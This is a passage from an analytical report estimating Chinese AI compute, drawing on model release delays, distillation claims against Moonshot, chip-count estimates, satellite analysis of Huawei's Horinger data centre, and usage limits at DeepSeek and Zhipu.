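The American companies say Chinese developers distill their models on a large scale. Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in September 2026, and OpenAI accused users connected to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, Constantin reports. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the text V3 was trained on. That is far too little to give a model its general knowledge, but a lot for post-training.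 Safeguards against distillation are therefore more likely to delay post-training or weaken the finished model than to delay pre-training.

Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says changes to the model's architecture and better training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Both accounts could be true, because a company can design a more efficient model and also train it on a rival's answers.

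The claim that safeguards slowed both companies is fairly believable, even though it rests on one person in each case, because anyone who says that a company is struggling without distillation is admitting that it relied on distillation, which breaks the American companies' terms of service. Constantin writes that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. If those are good substitutes, the safeguards may delay Moonshot by a few weeks rather than months.

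Limits on distillation and scarce compute are also hard to separate as causes of delay. A developer that loses access to a stronger model's answers can generate more attempts with its own model, but this takes more chips. Safeguards against distillation would therefore delay a company with 20,000 chips more than one with 200,000. Even if these safeguards were the immediate cause of GLM-5.5's delay, Zhipu might have met its release date with more compute.

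### R2 and the trouble with Huawei's chips

DeepSeek never announced a date for R2, the expected successor to R1. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the company had planned to release R2 in early May and wanted to release it sooner, but it had not done so by the end of May.

In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for serving. One person told the newspaper that the problems with Huawei's chips were the main reason for R2's delay. Another also blamed slow data labelling, which fits Liang's later remark to investors that high-quality labelled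 data was a bottleneck. Liang was also reportedly unhappy with R2's progress and wanted more time to improve it.

DeepSeek never released a model called R2. Instead, it updated its existing models, releasing a new version of R1 at the end of May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Users could switch V3.1's long reasoning on or off, so DeepSeek no longer needed a separate reasoning model. Its next new large model was V4, in April 2026, 15 months after R1. DeepSeek may therefore have partly absorbed R2 into other models, which makes it hard to say how late R2 was.

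If the Financial Times was right, a lack of suitable chips delayed R2, even though DeepSeek had Nvidia chips to fall back on. It lost time because it tried to do without them, at the urging of the Chinese government. A count of its chips in spring 2025 would not have predicted the delay. The American controls still contributed, since Beijing would have had less reason to promote Ascends if Chinese companies could buy any Nvidia chip they liked.

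Companies with plenty of chips also release models late. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters. The next month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed it because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Zhipu was attempting a model four times the size of its last one, so it could easily have had similar trouble. A delay of a month or two would also be unremarkable at any AI company.

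Commercial reasons can also hold back a release. The Information reported in June 2025 that staff at Chinese cloud companies expected a strong R2 to overwhelm their supply of Nvidia chips. A developer expecting such a shortage might delay its model until it or its partners could serve it, and that delay would be evidence about serving compute. This explanation seems less likely for GLM-5.5 if Zhipu was still training it.

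### Large models that arrived anyway

Moonshot's K3 is the best evidence that Chinese companies could still train large models despite export controls. When it came out in July 2026, it was the largest model that any company had promised to make available for download. Moonshot judged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol but outperformed the other models the company tested. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traces K3 to months of work that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had described at an Nvidia conference in March.

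K3 probably cost less to train than its size suggests. It contains 896 "experts", or separate blocks of parameters, but sends each token through only 16 of them. Each token therefore uses about 50 billion parameters, plus the parts of the model that all tokens share. If the shared parts are small and Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, a number it has not confirmed, the final run would resemble the example at the start of this section and would have cost roughly $15 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company can thus train a very large model with a few thousand good chips, although it also has to pay for the experiments that come first.

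K3 is weaker evidence about what will happen under the new rule, because Moonshot apparently trained it with the overseas chips that the rule restricts. K3 shows that the controls in force until November 2026 left Moonshot enough compute to train a model of this kind, but not that Moonshot could do the same using only chips in China. Better methods may make up for some of the lost compute. If Moonshot improved its efficiency by another factor of 2.5, it could lose 60% of its training compute and still make the same progress.

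K3.1 Pro, released on 24 October, is also evidence against a severe shortage of training compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", much of it for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot did this work in the three months after it paused subscriptions in July. It either had separate chips for training or gave training priority over new customers, so the pause did not mean that training had stalled. Serving capacity had probably recovered by October. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro with a faster version that runs at two to three times the speed, and Caixin's *Kimi迭代3万亿参数大模型 首次推出Pro版本模型* (2026) reports that Moonshot also lowered its prices.

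In mid-November Caixin wrote that Chinese labs were releasing new models more slowly and looking to other products for growth. But DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent had all released models that autumn or were about to. Updates such as K3.1 Pro need much less compute than a new model, so a company short of training compute could keep releasing them while its next big model was delayed.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but released GLM-5.4 on the 23rd of that month instead. It made the new model, which has about 750 billion parameters, by training GLM-5 further. GLM-5.4 passes each token through its 78 layers but runs the middle 28 twice, for a total of 106 (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). The repetition takes roughly 36% more arithmetic but very little extra memory. Zhipu avoided pre-training a larger model, but GLM-5.4 needs more computing power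 each time someone uses it.

Zhipu says GLM-5.4 is about as intelligent as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, the size it planned for GLM-5.5. It supported the method with a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, where running the middle layers twice raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 56% for about 10% more training compute. Maier points out that Zhipu published no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself. The company reported only that the model beat GLM-5.3 in 51% of comparisons and lost in 23%, without describing the tasks or saying who judged them. This suggests that GLM-5.4 improves on GLM-5.3, but not that it can substitute for the much larger GLM-5.5, which is late.

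## Do the signals agree with independent estimates of Chinese compute?

Several research groups have tried to count China's AI chips from sales records, customs data, indictments and satellite photographs. They usually count in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by an H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5 each.

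ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that it lies between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
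| Overseas chips that Chinese users reach remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. The figures for smuggling and remote use come from simulations that draw each unknown input from a plausible range and add up the result, 200,000 times over. Their accuracy depends on those ranges. When American prosecutors revealed a plot to divert $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, the median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

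A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need and reached nearly the same total. The two authors compared notes only after finishing. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but with ranges this wide it could be luck.

H100-equivalents measure computing power for training better than for serving. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving.

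More than a third of the total is overseas, where the November 2026 rule applies. Chinese developers can probably use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data back and forth. The chips in a training run exchange results mostly with one another, inside the data centre, and Moonshot reportedly relied on chips abroad to develop K3.

### Is China's share 5%, 10% or 14%?

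If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk assumes, China can use about 14% of them. Epoch AI's own figures are lower. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. *Geopolitics of AI* gives China about 10% of all compute sold since 2022, and the United States 72%.

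Most of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of 22 million. The paper also implies that China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million, which is 5.5% of the world total. Adding the smuggled chips brings China's share to 8.5%, and adding the million overseas chips estimated by ChinaTalk brings it to 13%.

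The 5% figure therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers can use. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because much of China's infrastructure is hidden.

The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the total. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. It added up allegations in indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that figure for false claims and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The combined 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. It is this wide mainly because the share of smuggling that investigators catch is unknown and could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%.

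SemiAnalysis believes the total is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or more if some of the chips are newer, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. The paper also points out that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it shipped them, and many of the servers contain no AI chips. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

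Smuggling cases also show how much buyers pay for chips, which usage limits do not. Epoch AI found that chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Such premiums are direct evidence that compute is scarce. By November 2026, the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen sharply to $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

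### How much compute do Chinese chipmakers add?

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. Chip counts overstate the compute supplied by the other domestic chipmakers. For example, Alibaba's T-Head had sold about 470,000 chips, but together they equal only 70,500 H100s, or 0.15 of an H100 per chip.

Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 vary, but in all of them it is a small fraction of American output. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. American companies will make about 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be 1% to 2% of theirs. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and puts its output at just under 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign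 Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's.

Memory is a large part of the problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor), and export controls restrict China's access to it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would leave Huawei producing about 1% as much compute as Nvidia.

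In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This fits the forecasts, since a chipmaker with unsold stock would be unlikely to turn away foreign customers.

### Counting cooling towers at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) closely examines a Huawei data centre campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI sites in China.

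Cottier and Bye first looked at the cooling units on the roofs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number, type and size of these units indicate how much power a building can support. They excluded one of the three zones because it had few cooling towers. The four buildings with dense cooling could support about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four appeared to be running, judging by water vapour above a tower and coloured ghost images around fans that had moved while the satellite took its picture.

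Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then assumes that the buildings were equipped with the chips Huawei was selling at the time, with a four-month delay between sale and use. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks hold equipment, the reported rate for the area. The resulting estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together draw 170 megawatts and amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

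The largest operating AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has about 7% as much compute. Its 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's total. Horinger uses 18% as much power as Colossus 2, so it produces less than half as much compute per megawatt.

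Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so Horinger isn't an unusually weak example. But the comparison is between single sites, and a country can spread its chips over many. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger held only about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold.

Horinger is also large compared with what Chinese models need for training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that pre-training Moonshot's K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. This estimate counts 104 billion active parameters, about twice what the model's experts alone would give. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that pre-training in about 49 days. Cunningham rates the 910C as roughly equal to the 950DT for training, so Horinger could do it in about three weeks if its buildings could work as one cluster and Huawei reserved the whole site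 for the job. China's largest sites are much smaller than Colossus 2, but a Chinese laboratory with sole use of one would have enough compute for a model like K3.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

Estimates for a single company are even less certain than those for the country. Converting the figures for DeepSeek into H100-equivalents widens the disagreement, because the chips differ so much in speed.

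| Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Closed-door discussion, early 2025: 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s | About 6,000 |
| Dylan Patel's guess: more than 50,000 Hopper chips | 7,500 if all were H20s, 50,000 if none were |
| Liang's leaked minutes, July 2026: about 20,000 H-series chips | 3,000 if he meant H20s, 20,000 if H100s |
| AI Futures Project: barely 1% of the world's advanced compute | 100,000–200,000 |

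The last row comes from a passing forecast for 2026 in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which gave no chip count. The row corresponds to a world stock of 10 to 20 million. Without that row, the figures still range from 3,000 to 50,000. Liang's figure deserves the most weight, since he would know, but it dates from well after the first two and its unit is ambiguous.

Even a correct chip count would leave the amount of computing power in dispute. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips was equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham finds this reasonable for serving models but estimates that Nvidia's GB300 trains them eight to ten times as fast as Huawei's Ascend. By that estimate, the 16,000 chips would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips for training.

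DeepSeek's pause in February 2025 doesn't show which early estimate of its chip total was right. A small total could explain the pause, because a company with 50,000 chips could have doubled DeepSeek's serving fleet by moving fewer than 5% of them. But DeepSeek may have had more chips and kept them for research. Neither its total nor the share it was willing to use for serving users is public.

Usage limits have the same problem. Satellite photographs wouldn't help much either, because DeepSeek may rent space or chips in buildings full of other companies' equipment.

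### Does Zhipu have a gigawatt of chips?

When Zhipu reopened its coding subscriptions in July 2026, Yicai reported that the company had established a one-gigawatt data centre using only domestic chips. Zhipu had also reportedly added more than 50,000 chips. Both figures could be true, but at least one must include equipment that was not running.

At Horinger, 113,000 chips draw 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Cunningham's figure of 23 megawatts for 16,000 Ascend chips works out to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At 1.5 kilowatts each, Zhipu's 50,000 chips would use 75 megawatts, less than a tenth of a gigawatt. To use a full gigawatt, each chip would need to draw 20 kilowatts.

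A full gigawatt would run about 667,000 such chips, or 500,000 if a quarter of the power went on cooling and other losses. Even at the lower figure, a start-up with $140 million of revenue in half a year would have had to acquire more than half as many chips as the roughly 907,000 910Cs Huawei had sold to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Its data centre would have had 750 to 1,000 megawatts for computing equipment, compared with 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's broad search of Chinese sites found nothing close to that.

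The remaining explanation is that one gigawatt is the planned size of the site, and that Zhipu had switched on perhaps a tenth of it. Later reporting that the centre was only partly in operation supports this. American companies also announce capacity before it is running. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at a site that was supposed to have reached a gigawatt. Colossus 2 has since come close to a gigawatt, and Zhipu's centre may too, but only if Chinese factories can supply the chips.

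Seventy-five megawatts is still a lot for Zhipu. If the chips are as fast as 910Cs, 50,000 of them are equivalent to 38,000 H100s, nearly twice the higher reading of Liang's figure for DeepSeek. The chips could well have allowed Zhipu to end its restrictions.

### Direction, timing and size

The shortages are consistent with estimates that Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones. Chinese companies have kept running out of compute even as their supply has grown, so demand must have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, a period that includes all of Zhipu's restrictions and the start of Moonshot's pause.

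DeepSeek's November 2026 limits are a good example, because the company could have imposed them without losing any chips. Cunningham calculated around the end of July that 16,000 Ascend chips, mostly running V4-Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's paid services then needed perhaps 3 to 10 trillion, so the chips would have been enough. About 1.1 trillion a day came through OpenRouter at the time, but by mid-November V4.1-Flash alone was handling nearly 8.5 trillion a day there. Although other hosts took some of that traffic and the newer model needs less compute per token, growth on this scale could easily have used up DeepSeek's spare capacity.

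Start-ups' notices matched the timing of changes in China's chip supply poorly, and Tencent's accounts were a better guide. The largest sudden loss of legal supply came in April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20. DeepSeek paused top-ups two months earlier, and Zhipu capped subscriptions nine months later. Tencent's capital spending fell in the third quarter of 2025 and recovered in 2026, around the time new buildings opened at Horinger.

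Usage limits don't show how much compute Chinese firms have. Lin Junyang said that American compute might exceed "ours" by 10 to 100 times, which looks too high as a comparison of the two countries. Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China give a ratio of about seven, and Chinese firms narrow the gap by renting some American and other foreign compute. Lin's range is reasonable for individual companies. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, which is 87 times the higher reading of Liang's figure for DeepSeek in mid-2026.

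The gap between companies is wider partly because, as Liang complained, China spreads its chips over so many companies. Meituan, best known for delivering food, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and thinks the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar, which would make them equivalent to about 17,000 H100s. That is a large fleet by DeepSeek's standards, and few people would list Meituan among China's leading AI laboratories.

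### Idle data centres during a shortage

The evidence from early 2025 fits the shortage signals worst. DeepSeek was refusing payments from customers because it was short of servers, but only weeks later, in March, MIT Technology Review reported that many of China's new AI data centres stood unused. It cited Chinese outlets that put idle capacity at up to 80% of what had recently been built. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or roughly $1.80 per chip per hour, which is close to the ordinary price elsewhere.

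Much of the idle capacity was probably of little use to a leading laboratory. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built data centres quickly, often in remote places with cheap electricity, and filled them with whatever chips they could get. Suppose 100 such centres have 1,000 chips each and half of the chips are idle. The country then has 50,000 idle chips, but no single site has the 5,000 closely connected chips that a developer might need for a training run.

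Software makes this worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so a laboratory might refuse idle domestic chips even if they were free.

These explanations work better for training than for serving. Some of the spare capacity was probably used to serve R1, but on other companies' clouds rather than DeepSeek's own service.

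The low rents are harder to reconcile with a shortage. If H100s could be rented in China at an ordinary price in March 2025, they weren't scarce for jobs that needed only a few servers, and DeepSeek's pause a month earlier is poor evidence that they were. Larger clusters may still have been scarce, because the price of one server doesn't reflect the difficulty of finding 250 of them in the same building. Black-market prices were surging by November 2026, so a general shortage of advanced Nvidia chips is much more plausible for that date than for early 2025.

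Idle chips also complicate the national estimates, which mostly count chips sold rather than chips in use. In an extreme case, 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. At one H100-equivalent each, they would equal about a fifth of ChinaTalk's national total. An estimate based on Nvidia's sales would count them as part of China's compute, although they aren't running.
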